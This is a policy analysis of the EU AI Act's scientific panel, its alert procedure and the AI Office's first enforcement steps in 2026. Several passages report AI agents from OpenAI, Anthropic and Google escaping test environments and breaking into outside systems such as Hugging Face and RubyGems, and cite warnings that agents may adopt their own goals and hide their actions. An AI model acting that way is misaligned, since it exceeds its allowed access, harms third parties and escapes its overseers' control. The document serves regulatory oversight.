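Independence in the Act means independence from providers. During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or GPAI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. They must also publish a declaration of interests. The form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers current investments, as well as jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research funding from the past five years. Members must also disclose any relevant interests of their partners, parents and children.

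The rules forbid current ties to providers but only require disclosure of past ones. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI, which is useful experience on a panel that has to judge what a developer's safety team should have noticed.

Contracts are a harder problem because the regulation forbids them between a provider and the expert, but does not make clear whether the ban extends to the expert's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release. The declaration form does include a question about support for the applicant's research organisation.

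The rules do not exclude people who campaign for stricter regulation. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the three groups behind November's open letter calling for full enforcement. A company that faces an alert will bring up links like this.

Critics could also attack the EU panel from the other side. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that a separate UN panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Rich backers of AI companies have also funded a lot of AI safety research, so similar questions about the EU panel would not be surprising.

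The voting rule protects the panel better than the declarations do. If 20 members came from the frontier-risk field and always voted together, they could ask for a company's documents on their own, but they would need 11 more votes to issue an alert.

Abate's position is the most awkward because he is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone when they work for the panel. If he keeps both roles, he could vote for an alert and then advise the office on how to respond to it. The secretariat, which is responsible for managing conflicts of interest, should ask him to stay out of such votes.

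### What an alert can be about

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- A GPAI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A GPAI model meets the conditions in Article 51 for models with systemic risk.

Suspicion is a low standard, and the panel does not have to prove that a company broke the law. But the risk must be concrete, so the panel cannot use an alert to give a general warning. If members think new models are becoming harder to monitor, they can write an opinion about it. For an alert, they have to identify a particular model, explain what is wrong with it and give a contact point for its provider.

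Alerts about classification are meant to catch models that ought to be in the systemic-risk class but are not. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* presents them as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring. Members can sometimes make the case from published figures alone. Suppose a company releases a model with 70 billion parameters and reports that it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training took

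6 × (70 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 1.26 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the 10^25 threshold. If the company has not notified the Commission, the panel has good grounds for an alert without seeing any internal documents.

Dealing with a dangerous model below the threshold is more complicated, because the Commission can test a model specifically to investigate systemic risk only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. It would have to designate the model first, or request information and show that the answers were insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows designation after an alert about a concrete risk but does not mention alerts about classification. This looks like a drafting error, and it makes little difference because the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative. Still, a careful panel would argue both concrete risk and classification whenever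 it could.

An alert about an unreleased model is the easiest to challenge. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If a court ruled that it does not, the panel could still write to the AI Office about such a model, but the Office might have no power to follow up.

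### Where the evidence comes from

Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without the AI Office's permission. They can run their own tests on publicly available models, read companies' published safety reports and use information that other people send them. Outside researchers, who cannot use the Commission's complaint tool against model providers, can therefore write to a panel member instead, although no member is obliged to reply.

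The panel can also hold hearings. The Commission publishes the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing would be much better suited to an academic dispute about test methods than to evidence from an AI company employee who is nervous about being identified.

For a provider's internal documents, the panel depends on the Commission. Under Article 91 the panel may submit a "duly substantiated request", and the European Commission may then ask the provider for the information. The implementing regulation sets out the procedure:

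1. At least 20 members authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
2. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the information, and why the request covers no more than the task needs.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
4. If it agrees, the Commission can send the provider a request for information.
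5. The rapporteur promises to use the documents only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will keep them safe.

Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can make such a request. Members who start work on an alert by themselves might not have a rapporteur, and would then have to ask the secretariat to appoint one, even if their complaint was that the AI Office had ignored the problem.

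The secrecy rules create another difficulty, because only the rapporteur and contributors may read the provider's documents, and only for a limited time. If there are three of them, as is usual, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would vote on evidence they had not seen. The provider might later argue that most of the panel did not know what it was voting for. The rapporteur would be wise to base the alert on tests that every member can check, and to use the confidential documents only as support.

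If the AI Office turns down a request, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions. The regulation provides no appeal, but the panel can submit a narrower request or issue the alert on the evidence it has. A refusal could strengthen the panel's position, because the AI Office could hardly dismiss an alert for lack of evidence after declining to collect that evidence.

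### The vote and the AI Office's decision

An alert requires a majority of all members, not just those who vote. If only 40 take part, 31 of them, more than three quarters, must agree. The panel's rules of procedure may allow a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing. That would make alerts much easier to pass, but also weaker, because the provider's lawyers would ask how many members had read the text.

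Once the panel has voted, it sends the alert through a secure online interface. The text must describe the facts and the reasons for the alert, and may include any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel can later correct or withdraw the alert.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. It can ask the panel questions during that time, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answers arrive. Nothing limits how often it can do this, so an overworked or unwilling office could take much longer than two weeks without formally missing the deadline.

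The AI Office must inform the AI Board before acting, but the Board has no veto. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures, so the experts stay involved after a successful alert.

The AI Office closes an alert if it decides not to act. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for this or to tell the Board, which is a serious gap. The AI Office must give reasons, though, when it refuses the panel's request for information or tells a national authority that it cannot have the panel's help. The Commission could easily fill this gap by promising to answer every alert in writing and to send the Board a copy.

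### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a model in December 2026, and the model turns out to be good at helping people grow a dangerous virus. All the intervals in this example are invented except the two-week limits.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January | A member who knows virology notices that the model reliably corrects mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure |
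| 25 January | Two colleagues have repeated the result, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors |
| 1 February | 20 members authorise a request for the company's own biological test results |
| 15 February | The AI Office agrees, and the Commission gives the company four weeks to reply |
| 15 March | The company replies |
| 22 March | The rapporteur and contributors get access to the documents |
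| 12 April | 34 members vote for an alert, and the panel sends it |
| 19 April | The AI Office asks how often the model's advice was wrong |
| 26 April | The rapporteur answers, and a new period of two weeks begins |
| 10 May | The AI Office decides in favour of an evaluation and informs the Board |
| 1 June | After consulting the Board, the Commission orders the company to give access to the model |

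The decision to evaluate comes 17 weeks after the first suspicion. Getting the company's documents takes seven of those weeks, far longer than the AI Office needs to consider the alert. If the members relied on their own tests instead, they could vote on 1 February. If the AI Office then had no questions, it would have to decide by 15 February, five weeks after the first suspicion.

Even five weeks is too long to wait in an emergency. The Commission can open an investigation or order interim measures without an alert, so a panel member who believes people are about to get hurt should phone the AI Office. The formal procedure is more useful when officials have heard the warning and not acted on it.

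### The panel's first six months

The panel held its first regular meeting remotely. On 9 October 2026 the members held a special meeting with Virkkunen on the recent loss-of-control incidents. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and whether models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

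In November the chair and vice-chair introduced the panel's work to the Advisory Forum (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced it to the AI Board (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Contact with the Board could be useful because its member governments would hear about any measure following an alert.

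According to the European Commission, members at the in-person meeting on 23 November spent the morning hearing updates on enforcement and on the subjects where the AI Office wants scientific help. They could also propose topics. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

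By early December the Commission had not announced any qualified alerts, and its account of the November meeting does not mention one. An unpublished alert is possible but unlikely. The AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the most obvious cases, so an alert about their models would have added little, and the panel was still deciding what to work on. The absence of alerts is therefore weak evidence about whether the panel would use the power. A better test will come when members are worried about a model that the AI Office has not begun to investigate.

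### How much pressure an alert creates

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot require the Commission to act when the article leaves it a choice.

The Future of Life Institute's explainer on the panel describes an alert as allowing the Commission to request information, evaluate a model and ask for measures. This is correct but could mislead, because the Commission can do all of these things without an alert. In law, an alert adds little more than a deadline and a document, and an official who does not want to investigate can close it.

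The document may still matter a great deal. Suppose the AI Office closes the alert about the virus model in May, and in September someone uses the model to try to make a weapon. Members of the European Parliament would want to know who had been warned. The officials responsible would have to explain why they had overruled a majority of the Commission's own scientific advisers, and most would rather open an investigation than risk having to do so. This pressure is strongest when the possible harm is sudden and easy to trace to one model. It is much weaker for slow harms, such as gradual manipulation of public debate, because no single event would prompt anyone to look for the old alert.

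The Commission faces little direct legal risk if it ignores an alert. EU courts do not normally order it to use a discretionary power, and the panel would probably have no standing to sue. But an alert can help the Commission when it does act. If a company argued that an order to hand over its model's weights was disproportionate, the Commission could show the judges that 31 or more independent experts had reason to suspect a serious risk. An alert could help the company instead if the AI Office had looked at the concern and closed the alert without acting, because the company's lawyers would point this out if the Commission later accused it of negligence over the same concern.

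Political pressure also depends on whether anyone outside the Commission knows about the alert. The implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". This requirement does not mention alerts. Since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68, one could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion and that the secretariat must publish it with any protected information removed. The Commission could reply that publication would damage an investigation, which is a good reason for secrecy while an investigation is under way but a poor one after the AI Office has decided not to investigate. A journalist who requested an alert under the EU's freedom of information rules after the case was closed would have a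 reasonable chance of getting at least part of it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows what advisers can do when they are free to publish. In September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the panel announced a brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In the brief, it warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Bengio was free to discuss the findings publicly. As a member of the EU panel, he could gain access to documents that the UN panel cannot demand, but he could not reveal their confidential contents. EU panel members can still speak publicly about what they know from other sources, and they can resign in protest without a vote.

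The members are also less free of the Commission than the word "independent" suggests. The Commission chose them, appoints their rapporteurs, and will decide in 2028 whose terms to renew. Members who hope for a second term therefore have a mild reason not to embarrass the AI Office. The call for applications listed being "no longer capable of contributing effectively" as a ground for dismissal. The implementing regulation should prevail because it is the binding text, and it allows dismissal only of members who resign, lose their independence or break the rules on confidentiality.

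Lack of time may restrain the panel more than fear of the Commission. If an alert took the rapporteur 15 working days and each of the two contributors eight, and the other 57 members each spent half a day reading it, the total would be about 60 days of work. All of it would be unpaid unless the AI Office had requested the alert. People with full-time jobs might do this once or twice a year for a danger they took very seriously, but they could not monitor every new model.

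Staffing at the AI Office will also affect what an alert achieves. Two weeks is enough for a specialist to read an alert and ask a few questions, but an office with two contested cases under way may not have a specialist to spare. The easiest response would be to send the provider a request for information, which counts as a measure under the regulation, takes much less work than an evaluation and protects officials from accusations that they ignored a warning. Unless the safety unit grows, most alerts will probably lead only to such a request.

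## The first enforcement steps, August to December 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office mostly asked questions. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in August. In the autumn it asked further questions of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal investigation, compulsory model evaluation or fine under the rules for GPAI models.

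| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | The software library RubyGems stops accepting new accounts for four days after an intrusion by OpenAI's systems |
| By 22 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face |
| By 31 July | Anthropic discloses that a model entered three outside organisations |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
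| 1 September | The Commission confirms the requests at a press briefing |
| By 12 September | OpenAI confirms its part in the RubyGems incident |
| 18 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems |
| 9 October | The scientific panel meets Virkkunen about loss of control |
| October | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |
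| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or January |

### The August requests

The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU. Virkkunen confirmed them two days later in an interview with Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and some accounts use that date as the start.

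The letters dealt with two subjects: copyright and training data, and the safety and security of the most advanced models. On the first, the AI Office wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had to answer questions about copyright. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which draws on an interview with Virkkunen by the German news agency dpa, gives more than 30 as the total for copyright and safety together. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that all the companies received a common set and the largest developers received extra ones. The total is therefore probably a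 little over 30, with the safety questions going to a smaller group of unknown size.

At first the Commission did not name any of the companies that had received letters. By October Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese firms. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that MLex had identified Meta as another recipient. Receiving a letter does not necessarily mean that a company is suspected of breaking the rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the AI Office had not written to some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months, so a company that cooperated early may have avoided a formal letter.

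The safety questions covered three areas:

- how the provider protects its models and hardware, so that neither a person nor an AI system can steal the model;
- how much access external evaluators get, and what the provider does with safety advice from outside;
- how the provider monitors the model's use after release.

According to Constantin, Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These are good opening questions because they closely follow the duties in Article 55 and cover matters a regulator can learn very little about by using the finished product.

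It is still unclear whether a company can safely ignore such a letter. According to Euractiv, the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one, and the company would risk a fine only after that. This fits the competition-law meaning of the title "Simple request for information". But Inside IT describes the demand to the Chinese firms as binding. A developer with few assets in Europe is the most likely to test this by not replying.

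### How the AI Office learned of the incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training firm, also describes a formal report. Benifei complained of having to learn about the break-in from a company blog. Providers send incident reports to the AI Office, not to Parliament, so Benifei could have read about it on a blog even if officials already had the report. In both accounts, the information came from OpenAI.

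The earlier incident at RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby language, is more worrying because OpenAI filed no formal report. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the site froze new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files. Four months later, OpenAI confirmed that its systems had got into the platform and said they had used it only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

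A missing report is a breach only if OpenAI had to file one, and that is less certain than some coverage implied. The duty covers only "serious incidents", and Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Legislators wrote the definition with AI systems in mind. It covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
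- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A four-day freeze on new accounts at a software library does not fit easily under any of these. The Hugging Face break-in might fit the third if the agent reached personal data, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be, but Hennis doubts that OpenAI was required to make the report.

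The Code of Practice is stricter and expects signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI had confirmed its part in the RubyGems incident by 12 September, and six days later the AI Office still had no formal report. If the breach was serious, OpenAI missed the deadline even counting from 12 September. It might say that it did not know in May, and Euractiv describes the incident as recently discovered. Missing the deadline would count against OpenAI in any assessment of whether it follows the Code, but the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act.

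Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The RubyGems case supports this observation. The victim noticed the damage within days, but OpenAI did not publicly confirm its role for four months. The law is vague enough for a company to defend its silence.

### The October questions and the panel's part in them

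Press reports do not clearly distinguish the August letters from later ones. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic on the afternoon of 9 October. Five days later, Euronews reported that the requests concerned the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient.

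Bot Mutiny also says, wrongly, that Virkkunen disclosed the requests to the two companies in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. Rhein-Zeitung had reported them five days earlier, and Constantin points out that Virkkunen named neither company in Dublin. The speech covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, the same subjects as the August letters.

There was at least one later round of requests. In its report on the panel's November meeting, the Commission writes that the panel had contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic "since its special meeting on 9 October", so those questions cannot have been in letters from August. Most likely, a general request went out in August and a specific one about the incidents followed after 9 October. Stanciuc also dates the incident requests to October. The "additional information" that Uuk mentions in a newsletter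 of 24 November probably belongs to the same round, because the questions are nearly identical.

The AI Office asked the two companies for:

- all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether and where these had affected the EU;
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices;
- information on reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

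The first of these is the cleverest, because the AI Office asked about every breach instead of only Hugging Face, and so made each company commit itself to a list. If a whistleblower later reveals an incident missing from the list, the Commission can pursue the company for an incomplete answer, which is much easier to prove than inadequate risk management.

The questions also match the panel's concerns. At the special meeting, according to Bot Mutiny, members warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, and worried that many incidents might go unreported. A request for information on all containment breaches is an obvious response to that last concern.

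This suggests influence but does not prove it. The European Commission had chosen the meeting's subjects, so officials already had them in mind. The Commission says the panel contributed questions but does not identify them. A competent official might have asked for a full list of incidents without being advised to.

The panel seems to have contributed informally. Suggesting questions for a letter that officials already plan to send is faster than using the panel's formal route to a provider's documents and needs no vote, but it works only while the AI Office wants the help.

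### Reports of formal investigations

Several October headlines said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials were trying to find out what had happened, so the word was reasonable in its ordinary sense, but it was legally premature because the Commission had not opened proceedings that could end in a fine.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that such proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. Stanciuc, who summarised the report two days later, quotes a Commission spokesperson as replying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the two companies' answers. In that reply, the spokesperson did not deny the plan. The reply also shows that both companies had answered, so neither had refused outright on the grounds that the Act does not cover testing. They may still raise that argument if a case opens.

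The Commission has meanwhile been inviting the same companies to talk. Soares reports that in September von der Leyen promised to bring leading AI laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Virkkunen has been more critical, telling dpa that the industry's warnings about human extinction could be partly marketing, and that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Neither approach rules out a formal case, but officials who want the laboratories to cooperate on a voluntary slowdown have some reason to time one carefully.

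### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models from the Act until a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a GPAI model contains a similar exclusion. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the summer's incidents happened during testing, before the models reached the EU market. The exemption is therefore the companies' most obvious defence.

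Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it is a good one. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. He is right on this last point if the words have their ordinary meaning, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use, and a company that loses control of an agent is not supplying it to anyone.

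The Commission has given two different answers about enforcing the Act while a model is being tested. An unnamed official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. In its statement to Soares, however, the Commission relied on duties that cover the model's whole life.

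These two theories lead to different results. The table assumes that the company intends to sell the model in the EU.

| What happens | Does the Act apply on Scannell's reading? | If escape triggers it? | If duties last the model's whole life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company assesses an unreleased model's risks badly, but the model stays inside the test | No | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model breaks into a firm with EU customers | No | Yes | Yes |
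| An unreleased model breaks into a firm with no link to the EU | No | No | Yes |
| A model already on sale in the EU breaks out of a new test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The escape theory is easy to explain to the public, but the text of the Act gives it little support. Nothing in Article 2 ends the exemption because a test has gone wrong. The article does deny the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental break-in hardly fits the Act's definition of that term, which is temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data.

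The other theory has better support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends that a model will reach the computation threshold. Both provisions suggest that some duties begin before release.

A lawyer on Scannell's side could reply that Article 55 applies retrospectively. A company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market, and must then account for the risks created during the model's development. On this view, a laboratory that abandons a model after a disastrous test has no obligations to the AI Office for that model. That result is unattractive, but it follows from building the Act around products.

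A court would probably look for a reading that gives both provisions some effect. It might hold that the exemption protects research on models that won't be sold, while Article 55 covers the development of models that a company goes on to sell. Most frontier testing would then fall under the Act, because frontier AI companies mainly test models they hope to sell. But courts dislike heavy penalties where the law was unclear, so the fine could be much reduced even if the court agreed with the Commission that the duty applied.

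Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, raised with Soares a comparison to the EU's product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it never wanted the accident, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent one. The second approach suits Article 55, which is about precautions. It also suits the case that Bloomberg's sources describe, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

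The dispute would matter less if the models were already on sale. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the agent that entered Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models. If either was already available in the EU, the exemption could not cover it, regardless of what the company was testing. The exemption also might not cover an updated version of a commercial model, since the Commission's guidelines count it as the same model. Nor might it cover a new model that the company already used internally to run its service. The AI Office could settle much of this by asking for each model's training history and the date of its first commercial use.

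Both companies also signed the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter calls for managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a law, but having signed it, the companies would find it hard to claim they didn't know the Commission cares about testing. Harshvardhan Pandit suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promises under the Code to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. He also wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

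A case about the companies' response to the incidents would also avoid a timing problem. The break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, but the duty to reassess risks and fix weaknesses continued after that date. Answers to the October question about what each company has changed since then could supply the evidence.

### Speed and proof

The AI Office sent its first letters within 22 days of gaining its powers, in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. That was quick, though the Office had had a year to prepare them.

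The AI Office was slower to act on the incidents. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in by 22 July. If the specific questions went out only after 9 October, the companies received them more than 11 weeks after that disclosure. The AI Office spent part of that time on documents that the companies had volunteered, which it found insufficient. In the meantime, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a test. By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, officials were still reading replies.

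The delay does not necessarily come from a lack of staff. The US Federal Trade Commission, a much older and larger agency, reached roughly the same stage in the same month. It sent formal demands about safety incidents to the same two companies on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Starting with voluntary cooperation also has advantages, since a company's lawyers have less reason to inspect every sentence before the company sends its answers. But the timetable is discouraging for anyone who hopes the AI Office will act while an incident is still unfolding.

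The questions show that the AI Office, with the panel's help, knows what to ask, but they reveal less about whether it can check the answers. Suppose a company replies that its models breached containment four times in 2026. Officials could check that number only by examining the records of many test runs or by finding an employee who knows of a fifth case. Testing the model in December would help little, because it wouldn't show what the model did in May. For that, the AI Office would have to demand the logs and have enough engineers to read them.

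An evaluation would be the right way to check a different kind of claim. If a company writes that its new safeguards keep a model inside its test environment, specialists can try to reproduce the failure. The Commission has had the legal power to order such a test since August.

There is no sign that the Commission has carried out a compulsory evaluation of any model. The spokesperson's statement in December rules one out for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models up to that point. The Commission must consult the AI Board before it evaluates any company's model, and Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions no such consultation. A provider may have voluntarily let the AI Office test a model, but outsiders would not necessarily hear about that.

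The absence of a fine by December is almost no evidence about the AI Office's capacity, because the procedure is so long that even a well-staffed office would have struggled to impose one by then. The lack of an evaluation is stronger evidence, but it has several possible explanations. The safety unit of about 40 people may not have had a team free to run one, the Commission's lawyers may have worried that the research exemption covered the models involved, or officials may have wanted to read the replies first. Opening an investigation in December or January would not settle which explanation is right, because it mainly requires a decision rather than the engineers needed to order access to a model and test it well.

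## What other regulators show about law, staff and political will

The AI Office has been enforcing the rules for only four months, too short a time to tell whether it lacks staff or political backing more, but older regulators have longer records. The Commission has roughly twice as many people enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, as it has enforcing the AI Act. Ireland's Data Protection Commission applies EU privacy law to many of the largest technology companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office but no power to compel anyone.

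| | European Commission (DSA) | Irish Data Protection Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 6% of turnover | 4% of turnover | Cannot fine |
| Staff | About 138 full-time equivalents in 2025 | 295 at the end of 2025 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Annual budget | €42.6 million spent in 2025 | €29.1 million in 2025 | About £66 million |
| Wait for the first fine on a large technology company | 27 months | 31 months | – |
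| Main results | Fines of up to €550 million, binding commitments | €4.04 billion in fines since 2018 | Developers fixed weaknesses it found |

Each wait starts on the date when the companies' duties began. If the AI Office took as long, counting from August 2026, it would impose its first fine between November 2028 and March 2029.

### A larger team in the same Commission

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The first of them had to comply from August 2023. The maximum fine is twice the AI Act's.

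In 2025 the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff supervised these companies, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). By December they were responsible for 24 platforms and search engines, so there were nearly six staff for each. Two thirds of them were contract agents, so the AI Office is not unusual in relying on temporary staff.

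The platforms pay for this supervision through an annual fee. Kroet reports that the Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024, and that no company's fee may exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit. In 2025 the total was €54.8 million. Every company paid on time, but by March 2026 Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon and others had eleven court cases pending over the fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Those two cases are on appeal and are included in the eleven.

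A fee protects a regulator's funding from governments that would rather spend the EU budget on something else. The European Commission, which charges a fee for its DSA supervision, recruited 80 staff for that work in 2025, up from 51 the year before, but they arrived later than planned. It spent €15.7 million less on supervision than it had forecast. About €8 million of that was money budgeted for staff, enough to pay for all 40 of the AI Office's planned posts for a year.

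So a levy on AI providers would help the AI Office less than it might seem, unless the Commission also hired faster. The DSA's formula would also be poorly suited to AI companies. A provider with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one making a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were.

By the end of 2025 the DSA team had opened 19 formal proceedings and imposed one fine. That year it sent more than 80 requests for information and opened four new proceedings. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, most companies that received its letters in August will never face a formal case.

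Enforcement picked up in 2026. On 20 July the Commission imposed its largest DSA fine up to then, €550 million, on the Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). It also fined Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026).

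The Commission issued more fines after it hired more staff, as people who worry about capacity would predict. But some of these fines would probably have come in 2026 even without the new recruits, because the Commission had opened both marketplace cases in 2024 and cases of this kind take about two years.

The Temu case is the closest precedent for the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of studying its own marketplace. Temu has since promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform and "reliable metrics" for checking whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission has therefore shown that it can fine a company over a poor risk assessment. But its evidence included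 test purchases, and any official can order a toy and have a laboratory check it, while showing that a developer underestimated how much its model could help a hacker takes much rarer skills.

### The case against X

The Commission's first DSA fine shows how long even a fairly simple case can take. The Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, as a very large platform in April 2023, opened proceedings that December, and sent its preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025.

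Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) lists X's failings: a paid blue checkmark that misled users, a poor public archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders could see all three. Anyone could buy a checkmark or search the archive, and researchers could report that X had turned them away, but the Commission still needed two years to reach its decision.

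X then had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted the company's proposals, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported. The law got X to offer changes even while the company was fighting the fine in court, but it took 31 months from the opening of the case for the Commission to accept them.

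The harder parts of the X investigation have taken longer. In January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry into the algorithms that choose what X's users see, and opened another into Grok, X's built-in chatbot. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission had still not decided the case in early December.

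X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok, because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it, and that platforms should not be free to leave out integrated services.

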